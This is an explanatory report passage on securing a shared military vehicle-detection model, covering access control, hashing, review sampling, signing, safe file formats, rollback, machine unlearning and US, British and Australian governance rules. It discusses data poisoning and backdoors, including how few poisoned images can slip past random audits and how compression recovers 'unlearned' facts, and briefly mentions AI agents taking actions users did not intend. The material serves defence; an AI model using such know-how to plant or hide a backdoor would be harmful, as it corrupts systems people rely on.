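Every person and script that can change the model needs a separate account, and each script needs a named person responsible for it. If six analysts share an account, the log may not show which of them made a change. DoD tells organisations to limit both who can enter a system and which kinds of transaction they can carry out. Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions its tasks require. For example, Team A could add images to a holding area, but could not edit other teams' labels, start a training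 run or write to the model catalogue.

Separation of duties means that no one person can take a change from submission to release. For example, Team A submits the images, someone outside the team approves them, an automated service trains the model and a release officer signs it. A saboteur in Team A then needs an accomplice or a second stolen account.

These rules don't stop people from doing harm within their approved tasks, such as when a member of Team B marks military tankers as civilian. They also do little to stop administrators, who can often give themselves any permission. The agency can at least send its logs to a separate system where those administrators cannot edit them.

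### Quarantine and scanning

New images should go first to an isolated system. NCSC New Zealand recommends this for all data from outside sources, with automated scans for malicious content and poisoning before anyone moves the data to internal systems. Scans are good at finding malware, damaged files and exact duplicates. Quarantine is also the easiest stage to stop a classified spill, which happens when secret material enters a system not approved to hold it. Software can read the classification markings on each file, but it will pass an image that somebody has marked wrongly.

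The agency should also compute a hash of every image when it arrives. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If an image's hash at training time matches the one computed on arrival, the image has not changed since.

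Hashes can defeat the expired-domain attack described earlier. Such an attack on a large web collection costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60, according to guidance that Australia's cyber security centre published with the US National Security Agency and others (ASD's ACSC, 2025). If the curators publish a hash for every image, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect and discard it. But a matching hash is no evidence that the original was accurate, so an image that was already false when Team A received it will pass this check.

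ASD's ACSC also recommends that whoever changes a data set sign the new revision, and that the agency keep a ledger where people can add entries but not edit old ones. If Team A later crops an image, the cropped version becomes a new entry. This means a saboteur cannot poison the data, wait for the training run and restore the original without leaving a record.

### How many images should a reviewer check?

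If a share *b* of a large batch is bad and a reviewer checks *n* images chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad image is

chance = 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of Team A's images are bad, a reviewer who checks 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one bad image. Checking 300 raises the chance to about 95 per cent. Once the agency has mixed the batch into the full collection, checking 100 images gives only a 2 per cent chance, and the reviewer would have to check about 15,000 to reach 95 per cent.

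These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad image, but a reviewer may miss well-made poisoned images. If the reviewer recognises only a share *q* of the bad images, *b* × *q* replaces *b* in the formula.

| Share of bad images the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding one in 100 checked | Chance of finding one in 300 checked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 95% |
| Half | 39% | 78% |
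| One in ten | 10% | 26% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

An agency can estimate *q* by secretly adding some known bad images to the sample and counting how many the reviewer reports. The agency must remove these images before training, and the estimate applies only to the kinds of fault they contain.

If a perfect reviewer checks 300 images and finds no bad ones, that shows only that the batch probably contains fewer than 200. One of the adapter backdoors described earlier needed just 23. To be 95 per cent sure of catching a batch with 20 bad images, the reviewer would have to check about 2,800. At 30 seconds an image, that would take 23 hours, compared with two and a half hours for 300. Random checks are therefore good at catching careless labelling and crude attacks, but a patient attacker can use too few bad images for them to detect reliably.

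The other teams' changes need different reviews. For Team B, a second labeller should mark a sample of the tankers without seeing Team B's answers, because people tend to accept an existing label. For Team C, another engineer can read the changed lines of code. DoD wants manual and automated code reviews when material moves between environments. Nobody can check 100 million weights by reading them, which is another reason to leave training to a central service.

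### A controlled build

Once reviewers have approved the changes, a build service fetches the data and code, checks their hashes and trains version 2 without anyone logging in. This prevents an engineer from swapping in other data at the last minute or editing the weights by hand. If the training database fails its certificate check, ASD's ACSC advises teams to abort the run and then audit the whole database.

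A build service will train a model on poisoned data if a reviewer has approved it, and an intruder who controls the service can corrupt every model it builds. Intruders did this to ordinary software in 2020, when they hid malicious code in updates from the US company SolarWinds during the build, and the company then signed and shipped them.

The service should write a lineage record, which lists what went into the model and what happened to it, in order. SLSA, a framework for securing the way software is built, sets out what such a record contains. As *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) summarises it, the record identifies the builder, the instructions, the parameters, the environment and the hash of everything the build depended on. An AI bill of materials is the matching inventory of data sets, models, software and suppliers. For version 2, the two together might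 look like this:

| Ingredient | What the record holds | Who signs the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Supplier, version and hash | The engineer who imported it |
| Images | Hashes of the original 1,000,000 and Team A's 20,000, with their sources | Team A and an outside reviewer |
| Labels | The old and new label of every fuel tanker | Team B and a second labeller |
| Code | The exact version, including Team C's change, and all outside libraries | Team C and a reviewer |
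| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes and starting random numbers | The build service |
| Result | Hash of the finished weights, and test scores | The build service and the testers |

The inventory is most useful when someone outside the agency reports that a component has been compromised. After the attack on the Ultralytics library, for example, an agency with an inventory could have searched it for the corrupted releases and found every affected model within minutes, instead of having engineers inspect each project. But an inventory contains only what the people who compiled it knew and chose to declare, so it will list a poisoned data set as an ordinary component.

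### Tests against the current model

Testers should run versions 1 and 2 on the same images and compare them class by class, because an overall score can hide a serious loss. Suppose version 1 is right on 9,200 of 10,000 test images and version 2 on 9,250. Among the 200 images of fuel tankers, however, version 2 fails on 40 that version 1 got right and succeeds on only 10 that version 1 got wrong. A simple check on whether this could be chance is

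(losses − gains) ÷ √(losses + gains) = (40 − 10) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would very rarely produce a result of 4.2 standard errors. Version 2 is better overall but clearly worse at finding tankers, so an agency should set a minimum score for every important type of vehicle, region and sensor.

These tests catch ordinary faults, including damage from fine-tuning and merging. They can miss backdoors and any mistake that also appears in the test labels. NCSC New Zealand warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has also poisoned the reference data. A different contractor should label the test images, and contributors should not be able to see the images. Backdoor scanners can also run at this stage, with the limits described earlier.

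The testers also have to test the combination that operators will use, here version 2 with Team D's adapter attached. Only people cleared for Team D's compartment can run this test. DoD asks for another round of tests if administrators change the host system to fix a security flaw, in case the fix has affected the model.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a file's hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes the signature from the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one without the secret key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a signing system for software, does this and logs each signature for later checks.

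A model usually consists of several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over a manifest, which lists the hashes of all the files. The user's computer recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any differ.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is sound. If version 2 has learned a backdoor from Team A's images, the release officer's signature on it will still be valid. A signature added only at publication also does not reveal tampering between training and publication, so CoSAI advises organisations to sign both as soon as training ends and when they publish. Certificates that expire quickly reduce the risk that someone will steal a signing key and use it to sign malicious files.

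The signature should cover the whole bundle, meaning everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that surround a model, which organisations often leave unsigned even when they sign the weights. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents that attack. For the vehicle detector, the bundle should include the display threshold and the list of permitted adapters.

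Tools for signing models became practical in 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its tool that April (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The chip company NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In an experiment described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity. NVIDIA told the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) that adding signatures to its publishing process was seamless, but NVIDIA helped to write the standard.

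Checking signatures has spread more slowly than making them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that KServe, a widely used system for running models, still required signatures to be checked manually when a model was downloaded. Speed is not a good reason for this, since computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to delivery time, although a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. Neither method detects a change made after the check, for example by another program that can write to the same storage.

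Public software projects seem to check the models they use very little. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly for dangers such as unsafe file formats, and found 3,757 of them in use across more than 5,000 projects. The recurring patterns of code that loaded them showed no sign that anyone verified where a model came from, and developers often switched off the available protections. Classified networks may well be stricter, but their engineers learn from the same public examples.

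### The file that people run

Many users never run the weights that the developer signed. To fit a model onto a smaller computer, engineers compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. This quantization produces a new file with a different hash. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but that signature does not prove that the file came from the original weights.

A stronger check is to repeat the compression and compare the results. Software developers call this a reproducible build. After a decade of work, more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, pass this test. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried to apply it to 198 of the most popular collections of compressed language models. None recorded enough about the computer and software that produced the files to allow the test.

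The missing details matter because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps four digits turns 1,000 + 0.4 into 1,000, so adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Different processors and settings can therefore produce different files from the same weights. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Without an exact match, an attacker could hide changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights among the harmless differences, and a carefully targeted change could escape Liu and Tsai's statistical test.

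One setting made the compressed files identical on every machine tested, with almost no loss of quality. An agency that compresses its own detector for drones could fix such a setting, record it and have a second team repeat the work. Training is much harder to reproduce exactly, because it involves far more arithmetic and often spreads it over many processors.

### File formats that cannot run code

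The main file formats differ in how well they keep hidden code from running when someone loads a model:

| Format | What it stores | Can it run code on loading? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, Python's general format | Program objects, including whole models | Yes, by design |
| Pickle with PyTorch's weights-only setting | Weights and simple values | Restricted |
| Keras with "safe mode" | A written description of the model, plus weights | Meant to block untrusted code |
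| ONNX | Weights and a list of standard operations | Restricted to those operations |
| Safetensors | A short header followed by the weights | No |

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared most of these formats in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and looked for weaknesses in the ones their makers promote as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, including some in Keras's safe mode. A format that stores a complete model needs software to rebuild it, and that software can have flaws. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) explains that Safetensors avoids much of this danger because its simple layout prevents code execution. The engineer must then get the model's architecture from separate code, which also needs review.

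*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 6.6 per cent of the models released with weights on Hugging Face used Safetensors. *PickleBall* (2025) reported that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. Many popular collections offer both formats, so a user can load the riskier file by mistake. An agency can avoid this by refusing pickle files at quarantine or converting them on an isolated computer. Safetensors protects the computer that loads the model, but the weights can still contain a backdoor that affects the model's answers.

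### Monitoring after release

Before version 2 replaces version 1, the agency can run both on live images and have people review the cases where the two versions disagree. This may reveal problems that did not appear with the test images. After release, staff can watch for sudden changes in the number of detections by type, place and sensor. NCSC New Zealand says unusual outputs may be a sign of a backdoor.

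Monitoring works best on visible errors. An analyst will probably notice if the detector reports a tank in a supermarket car park, but nothing appears on the screen when it overlooks a launcher. To find such misses, the agency needs people to search a sample of images without the model's help, which takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### Going back to an earlier version

If version 2 starts to miss fuel tankers, the quickest remedy is to restore version 1 from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. Engineers must also restore the code, settings and adapters that worked with version 1, including Team D's adapter, which Team D has already tested with it. DoD notes that packaging a model in a container makes it easier to return to an earlier version.

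The agency loses the improvements from all three other teams until it can build version 3. Going back to a checkpoint also works only if the fault arrived after that checkpoint was saved. A backdoor in the public model that version 1 started from would be in every later version. If a malicious file gave an intruder access to the catalogue, the stored checkpoints may be corrupt too. The agency should therefore keep some copies offline and store their hashes separately.

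### Tracing the fault to a contribution

The lineage record narrows the search to what changed between the last good version and the first bad one. For version 2, those changes are the contributions from Teams A, B and C, each of which can be present or absent, giving eight combinations. If the agency kept the trial models from each team's own tests, it already has models for five combinations: version 1, each change alone, and all three together. Engineers then need to train only the three models that combine two changes.

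If the fault appears when A and B are both included, but not when only one of them is, the cause is an interaction like the one Clarke and colleagues produced. Ten contributions can be combined in too many ways to train a model for each, so engineers would have to start with large groups and divide them.

Influence functions use gradients from training to estimate how much each example pushed the model towards a particular output. This takes less computation than retraining the model, but investigators should treat the results only as leads. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned training data and remove its effect from the model.

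### Retraining without the bad data

The surest way to remove a contribution is to return to a checkpoint from before it arrived and train again without it. But if some unidentified poisoned data remains, retraining puts the backdoor back, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. If investigators find 150 of Team A's 200 poisoned images, the other 50 may be enough to do this. The agency should therefore leave out all 20,000 images in the team's batch until it has checked them again. It can do so only if its records show which images came in that batch.

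An agency can probably afford to retrain a vehicle detector in full, but perhaps not a large language model. If it only fine-tuned a supplier's model, however, it can go back to the supplier's weights and repeat the fine-tuning.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2020), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain models with less computation. As in the voting method described earlier, engineers train a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data. If the collection is split into ten shards of 102,000 images, removing one image means retraining one model on a tenth of the data. Engineers can reduce the computation further by adding each shard's data in stages and saving a checkpoint after each stage. If the image was added at stage eight, they restart from the checkpoint saved after stage seven.

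The saving disappears if the bad images are spread around. With *s* shards and *k* bad images placed at random, the number of shards to retrain is on average

*s* × (1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵏ)

For ten shards, this gives about four affected shards with five bad images, nearly nine with twenty, and all ten with 200. Keeping each contributor's data in as few shards as possible preserves the advantage of sharding. Like voting, sharding also reduces accuracy.

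### The limits of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen data by adjusting a trained model's weights. A simple method reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted examples. It takes much less computation than retraining, but the results so far are poor.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three language models. After a set of facts had apparently been removed from each model, they tried to recover them. One attack only compressed the model, without adding any information about the removed facts. The table shows the share of removed facts that returned when they then asked direct questions.

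| How the method makes the model forget | 8 billion weights | 14 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss on the facts | 86% | 80% | 78% |
| Treats the facts as examples of bad answers | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| Subtracts the weight change that taught the facts | 39% | 66% | 57% |
| Disturbs the first words of the answer | 4% | 51% | 0% |
| Scrambles the internal signals for the facts | 59% | 28% | 18% |
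| Shifts attention away from key words | 56% | 79% | 0% |

Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights, and the changes made by unlearning are often smaller than the rounding. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds both to 0.5, the change is lost. An agency might therefore remove a secret from its main model, compress the model for a drone and deploy a copy that still contains the secret.

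The zeros in the table are not reassuring either. With the attention method, Qian and colleagues recovered 91 per cent of the facts from the largest model by sampling its words more randomly. The method most resistant to recovery halved the smallest model's performance on reasoning tests. Indirect questions often revealed more than direct ones. For example, a model may fail to give a person's nationality but still name their country's continent.

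Newer methods do somewhat better. Unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) mostly survived compression, although one measure of memorised news text rose from about 1 to 6 on a scale of 100. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made a model slower to relearn removed material than common methods did, but it fell short of retraining. Other teams will also keep fine-tuning a shared model, and *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites several studies in which later training on different material brought back forgotten facts.

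Unlearning is no more dependable for removing the effects of poisoned training data. *Position* (2026) describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the bad behaviour, even though they were given the exact set of poisoned examples. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied widely with the type of attack and its setting.

### Sabotage and spills need different responses

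After suspected sabotage, the agency should take the model out of service, preserve every copy and log as evidence, restore a trusted version and then trace the fault. If operators have nothing better, an imperfect repair may be worth using for a few days, because making a backdoor work less often reduces the harm it does.

A spill of classified data is harder to undo. Suppose version 2 is on a Secret network and one of the Team A images it was trained on turns out to be Top Secret. Anyone who has copied the weights can keep trying to recover the image for years, as methods improve. The agency has to treat version 2 as Top Secret, because unlearning is not good enough to justify a lower marking, and rebuild from a checkpoint that was never trained on the image. It also has to find every copy of version 2, as well as compressed versions, merged models, any adapter trained on it, and any model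 trained on its detections.

If only Team D's adapter had contained the secret, the agency could have withdrawn the adapter and left the main model as it was, unless the adapter's detections had been used in training.

The two responses conflict over record-keeping, because investigators want to keep everything and security staff want to destroy the spilled image. ASD's ACSC accepts that an agency may have to delete old material even from a ledger that normally allows only additions. A sensible design stores the images separately and puts only their hashes and histories in the ledger, so staff can erase an image without losing the record of who submitted it. If investigators need a copy as evidence, they can keep it on a system approved for Top Secret material.

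### What the controls cost

The checks cause delays that add up. Team A's batch might wait hours for an audit, days for a training run and longer for someone cleared to test Team D's adapter. Meanwhile, operators keep using a detector that cannot recognise whatever the new images show. In a war, the delay could lead to more deaths than the sabotage the checks are meant to prevent. The checks also require some work to be done twice, such as labelling samples, repeating a compression or testing the old model beside the new one.

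No defence programme appears to have published how long its reviews take or how many faults they catch. The evidence from commercial companies mainly covers signing, which is the easiest part to automate. Debian's work on reproducible builds suggests that exact records are possible on a large scale but can take many years to achieve.

Reviewers who approve by habit are a harder problem than slow computers. If one batch in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and may never learn about the exception. Requiring more approvals can make this worse, because each reviewer assumes that the others have looked. Secretly planting errors helps keep reviewers alert and lets managers see who has stopped checking.

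It makes sense to focus most effort on the changes with the widest reach. Training code, starting models, signing keys and the build service can affect everything, and they change less often than data. A routine batch of data from a familiar sensor can pass with automated scans and a modest audit. Units that train models in the field within hours cannot wait for the full process. They could use a local model that expires after the mission, and quarantine its data before any of it reaches the shared model.

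## What do governments require of the teams that build these models?

American defence teams must carry out some of the checks just described, but many others are only recommended. Acts of Congress, presidential memoranda and the Pentagon's numbered instructions bind the agencies they cover. Guides, playbooks and joint publications with allies become binding only when an order or a contract incorporates them. A company that labels images for Team B may therefore have a contract that requires it to follow a recommendation that analysts inside the agency can ignore.

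### How a US defence system gets permission to operate

A US military system may run only if its authorising official has granted an authorisation to operate (ATO). The requirement goes back to a statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. The standards agency NIST turned the statute into a procedure, the Risk Management Framework, and the Pentagon made that procedure compulsory through DoD Instruction 8510.01. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes its steps:

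1. Each organisation prepares by setting its own policies, forms and expectations.
2. The project team rates the sensitivity of the information the system will handle.
3. The team selects controls, meaning security requirements, from a NIST catalogue of over 1,000. Most military and intelligence systems need several hundred.
4. The team puts the controls in place and collects evidence that they work.
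5. An assessor checks the evidence.
6. The authorising official decides whether the system may operate, for up to three years.
7. The team monitors the system for as long as it runs.

An approved hosting platform can supply more than 80 per cent of the controls, such as firewalls and login checks. The project team then has to handle only the controls specific to its own application.

An ATO covers a particular combination of people, processes and technology for a particular mission, so an agency that lends its vehicle detector to another unit cannot pass on its authorisation. The second unit's official may accept the first unit's evidence, a practice called reciprocity, but Carroll found that project teams often start again because officials want different controls and paperwork. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials. If a system holds compartmented intelligence,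 the intelligence community must also authorise it under its own rules, chiefly Intelligence Community Directive 503. Team D would probably need this second authorisation because of its images.

Carroll found no official figures for how long approval takes. One cybersecurity firm surveyed 20 of its own projects and found that approval took up to 36 months and that more than half lost time waiting for access to the websites involved. No central directory lists the approving officials and their powers, so project teams look for one who has time and, in some cases, is known for modest demands.

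### The model as a component

DoD's July 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity separates a model from the infrastructure layer, the hardware and software that host it. The infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate (ATO), while the model only needs to go through a shorter procedure called Assess Only. The team then adds the results to the host system's authorisation file. The evidence includes where the model came from, how engineers trained it, what security scans found, how it performed in tests and what has changed since. The lineage record for version 2 of the vehicle detector would fit well in this file.

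This arrangement avoids repeated work. If the detector runs on two approved networks and a drone, the team can assess it once and use the same evidence in three files. But when Team B relabels the fuel tankers and the agency retrains the model, all three files go out of date together, and three officials may have to consider the change.

The guide does not make authorising officials responsible for a model's performance, although it recommends that they take test results into account, so an authorised detector could be well protected and still be bad at finding tankers. NGA's accreditation pilot, which Whitworth announced in June 2024, comes closer to checking the model itself. NGA presented it as a standard way to evaluate geospatial models and manage their risks. The agency does not appear to have published pass marks or the number of models that have passed or failed, so outsiders cannot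 judge how demanding the scheme is. It is also unclear whether accreditation would carry over from one version of a model to the next.

DoD names the first five controls below when it explains how to assess algorithms, data and training. The other three come from its longer list for model development.

| Control | Meaning | Example for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to software and data | Compare the hash of the weights with the recorded one before loading them |
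| SA-11(1), code review | Examine code for flaws without running it | Scan Team C's image-shrinking code and read the results |
| SR-8, supply chain | Agree with suppliers on what they must report, and when | Require the labelling company to disclose a break-in |
| AU-6, audit review | Read the logs regularly and follow up anything odd | Ask why one account relabelled 400 tankers overnight |
| SI-4, monitoring | Watch the running system for attacks and unusual use | Raise an alarm when a user submits one image hundreds of times with tiny changes |
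| CM-5(4), dual authorisation | Require two people to approve certain changes | Make a release officer and a tester both approve version 2 |
| CM-2(3), earlier configurations | Keep previous versions | Store version 1 with its code and settings |
| SI-20, tainting | Plant marked data that will reveal a leak | Add an invented record and watch for it elsewhere |

The guide lists model poisoning as a threat, but the remedies it recommends mostly concern suppliers, access to the training environment and how engineers configure it. Those measures would do little to stop an approved member of Team A from adding a poisoned image.

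### What the guide leaves open

DoD describes the guide as advice on tailoring, which means choosing and adapting controls for AI, but the instructions it is based on are binding. A team that leaves out a control must record the decision so that the authorising official can weigh the risk. It may not skip whole steps of the procedure. If the evidence is inadequate, the official can grant only a conditional authorisation, with a list of faults to correct.

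The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but DoD recommends using it when those systems receive updates, where feasible, and during yearly reviews. A detector that entered service in 2023 might therefore meet the newer advice one piece at a time. The guide does not cover zero trust, the practice of checking every user and device at each request, even inside the network. It leaves compartmented intelligence to other policies, so the most secret shared models may follow rules that the public cannot read.

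An official may accept the risk of running an AI system without monitoring, provided that someone documents the reasons. DoD also acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

### Have newer Pentagon rules replaced it?

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, with more automation and continuous monitoring. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that it replaces the Risk Management Framework. The official chart, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, suggests a less drastic change, because it assigns each step of the old framework to one of the new phases.

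| New phase | Steps of the older framework |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select controls |
| Build | Implement controls |
| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorise |
| Operations | Monitor |

In July 2026, the online library of the Pentagon's chief information officer still listed the AI guide beside manuals for the older framework. In August, AI.mil, the website of the Pentagon's AI office, still listed Instruction 8510.01. The new construct therefore seems to change how teams carry out the steps without repealing the instruction that requires them. Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive reform so far but too recent to judge. It looks most useful for cloud software, and its benefit for AI on drones and other field equipment is uncertain.

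### What Congress has ordered

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems and models. The policy was due by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the annual defence act became law on 18 December 2025. It must cover tampering with models, malicious model files, data leaks, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and for training staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI.

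The list of threats does not name data poisoning, although attacks through suppliers can include it and Congress also asked for protection against corruption of AI systems. Congress also mentioned "unauthorized manipulation", which describes an intruder better than an analyst who mislabels tankers during an assigned task. The Pentagon could close that gap in its own policy. Congress required a report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well current practices work, where the gaps are and the risks from unauthorised AI software. Section 1512 does not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

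The act's next section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, and tells officials to weigh the costs of each requirement against its benefits. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls this an important first. The framework could make a real difference, because vague contracts have been a weakness. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed five weapons programmes and found that three had contracts with no specific cybersecurity process requirements when they were awarded. Contractors told the auditors that phrases such as "cyber resilient" did not explain what the government wanted.

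Congress also wanted faster approvals. Carroll explains that Section 1521 of the same act introduces mandatory timelines for authorisations, a way to appeal against delays, written reasons for late approvals and two reports to Congress a year. Previously, officials could get into serious trouble for approving a faulty system but faced no formal consequence for delaying a good one. The new rules bind military officials but not those in the intelligence community, so a system that needs approval from both can still be delayed by the intelligence community.

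Another provision of the act, which LawAI lists as notable, sets up a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. Lawfare warned that the Pentagon's push for speed might lead it to carry this out with less attention to safety than the wording suggests. But Lawfare found that Congress and the Pentagon largely agreed on cybersecurity.

In May 2026 a House subcommittee released its proposals for the following year's act, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. One would create a programme for reporting, tracking and correcting AI incidents and weaknesses, from development to operation. This might be the most useful proposal for shared models, because a unit that finds a fault in a common base model often has no routine way to warn everyone else who built on it. A second would set up a framework for quickly bringing new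 AI models into service on the Pentagon's main AI platforms. The final act may differ from these proposals.

### What the president has ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The dispute over Anthropic's updates to Claude, described earlier, concerned the same risk.

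The memorandum does not define a material change. The rule also covers only companies and adversaries, so it does not require approval when one government team changes a model that another team uses. Yet the same memorandum directs agencies to make the AI they build or customise available to others where possible. It also gave intelligence and defence leaders 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to start joint exchanges of data and models across separate secure networks. A strategy with baseline security practices was due on the same day, as was a set of standard testing methods. Both then had to go through White House review, so agencies could have begun to exchange models before the common security practices took effect.

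Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) went further, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. These criticisms concern the policy's purpose more than its security measures, which are fairly demanding as written. The memorandum's definition of incident response even includes data spills and unintentional loss of performance, two of the most likely faults in a shared model.

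A week later the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) tightened the rules for national security systems, the networks that handle classified, military and intelligence work. It lets an interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems, issue directives that every agency with such a system must obey. NIST's standards become the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The director of the National Security Agency can also issue emergency directives to protect a system from a serious threat. If investigators found a backdoor in a widely shared model, the director could presumably order agencies to disconnect it without waiting for each authorising official.

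To obey such an order, an agency would have to know which of its systems contain the model. NSPM-12 requires a yearly inventory of systems, but the inventory need only give the number of systems, not the models inside them. The AI bill of materials described earlier would list those models.

NIST is also working on control overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from the general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed five overlays, including one for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, such as a vehicle detector. Under NSPM-12, the overlays could become binding for classified networks, though the committee may have to decide whether an overlay counts as a standard.

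### Allied advice

The two allied publications cited in earlier sections have no legal force. American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies issued the first in May 2025. They grouped the risks to AI data into unreliable supply chains, malicious changes, and drift, in which a model's inputs gradually stop resembling its training data. They recommended ten practices, including signatures, provenance records and secure deletion. The second, from March 2026, extends the advice to ready-made models and software.

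In October 2026, the NSA and other agencies added ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend (NSA, 2026). These practices are also advisory, but they are relevant wherever an automated agent can retrain or edit a shared model.

Agencies in several countries can agree on voluntary guidance without changing their laws, and they can revise it more quickly than a statute. Purchasing officers can also use its wording in contracts. But nobody has to report whether they follow it, so there is no public record of, for example, how many defence programmes check the hashes of their training data.

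### How Britain and Australia do it

The UK Ministry of Defence sets mandatory rules for its AI projects in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. In 2023, the ministry began replacing cybersecurity accreditation, a formal approval at one point in time, with a policy called Secure by Design, under which the people who own a military capability must manage its cyber risk throughout its life.

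The British approach suits a model that changes every month, because it does not rely on an approval given to an earlier version of the weights. But it gives the security decision to people who also have to deliver the project on time. The Pentagon deliberately separates those responsibilities, as Carroll explains, so that cost and schedule do not override security. The drawback is that an American authorising official has little reason to hurry.

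The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025. It asks developers to treat a major system update as a new version of the model and test its security again. This is more useful than most official wording for a model that many teams edit, because it ties testing to updates, but developers still have to decide which updates are major.

Australia's system looks more like the American one. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes the *Information Security Manual*, under which an authorising officer accepts a system's risks before it operates. For a Top Secret system, that officer is the directorate's head or a delegate. The government's protective security policy requires federal departments to apply the manual, though the manual itself is not a law. It lists events that may call for further risk management, including major architectural changes,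 new threats, a serious incident and a control that proves less effective than planned.

### How large a change needs a fresh assessment?

None of these governments gives a number.

| Rule or advice | What calls for another look |
|---|---|
| DoD's AI guide | A change in the system's risk, as judged by the authorising official |
| US authorisation practice, as Carroll describes it | A "significant" change |
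| NSPM-11 | A material change by a company, which needs the government's approval |
| British code of practice | A major update |
| Australian manual | A major architectural change, or one of several other events |

The American guide is the most detailed about models. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, but the team must still check that the model does not bring unacceptable risk and run new security scans. The authorising official makes the final decision. DoD also tells teams to decide, before a model enters service, which conditions should trigger retraining, but it sets no threshold for when a retrained model counts as new.

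Carroll illustrates the result with an invented drone project whose software needs updates soon after approval. The manager can install them and hope that nobody later calls them significant, or hold them back for months until the official's staff have time. Both choices are defensible under the rules but risky for the people using the drones.

Counting changed weights would not solve the problem. Training on Team A's images would change nearly all the detector's weights, most of them harmlessly. Raising the display threshold would hide some vehicles from every analyst without changing any weights. The Australian reference to architecture would not clearly cover either change, because both leave the model's structure unchanged, although other items on the list might apply.

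A test of behaviour is better, provided that the agency compares each version with the last one that assessors examined in full. Suppose it requires a fresh assessment whenever accuracy on any type of vehicle falls by more than one percentage point. If engineers release a version every month and compare it only with the one before, accuracy on tankers could fall by 0.9 points each time and be 10.8 points lower after a year without triggering an assessment.

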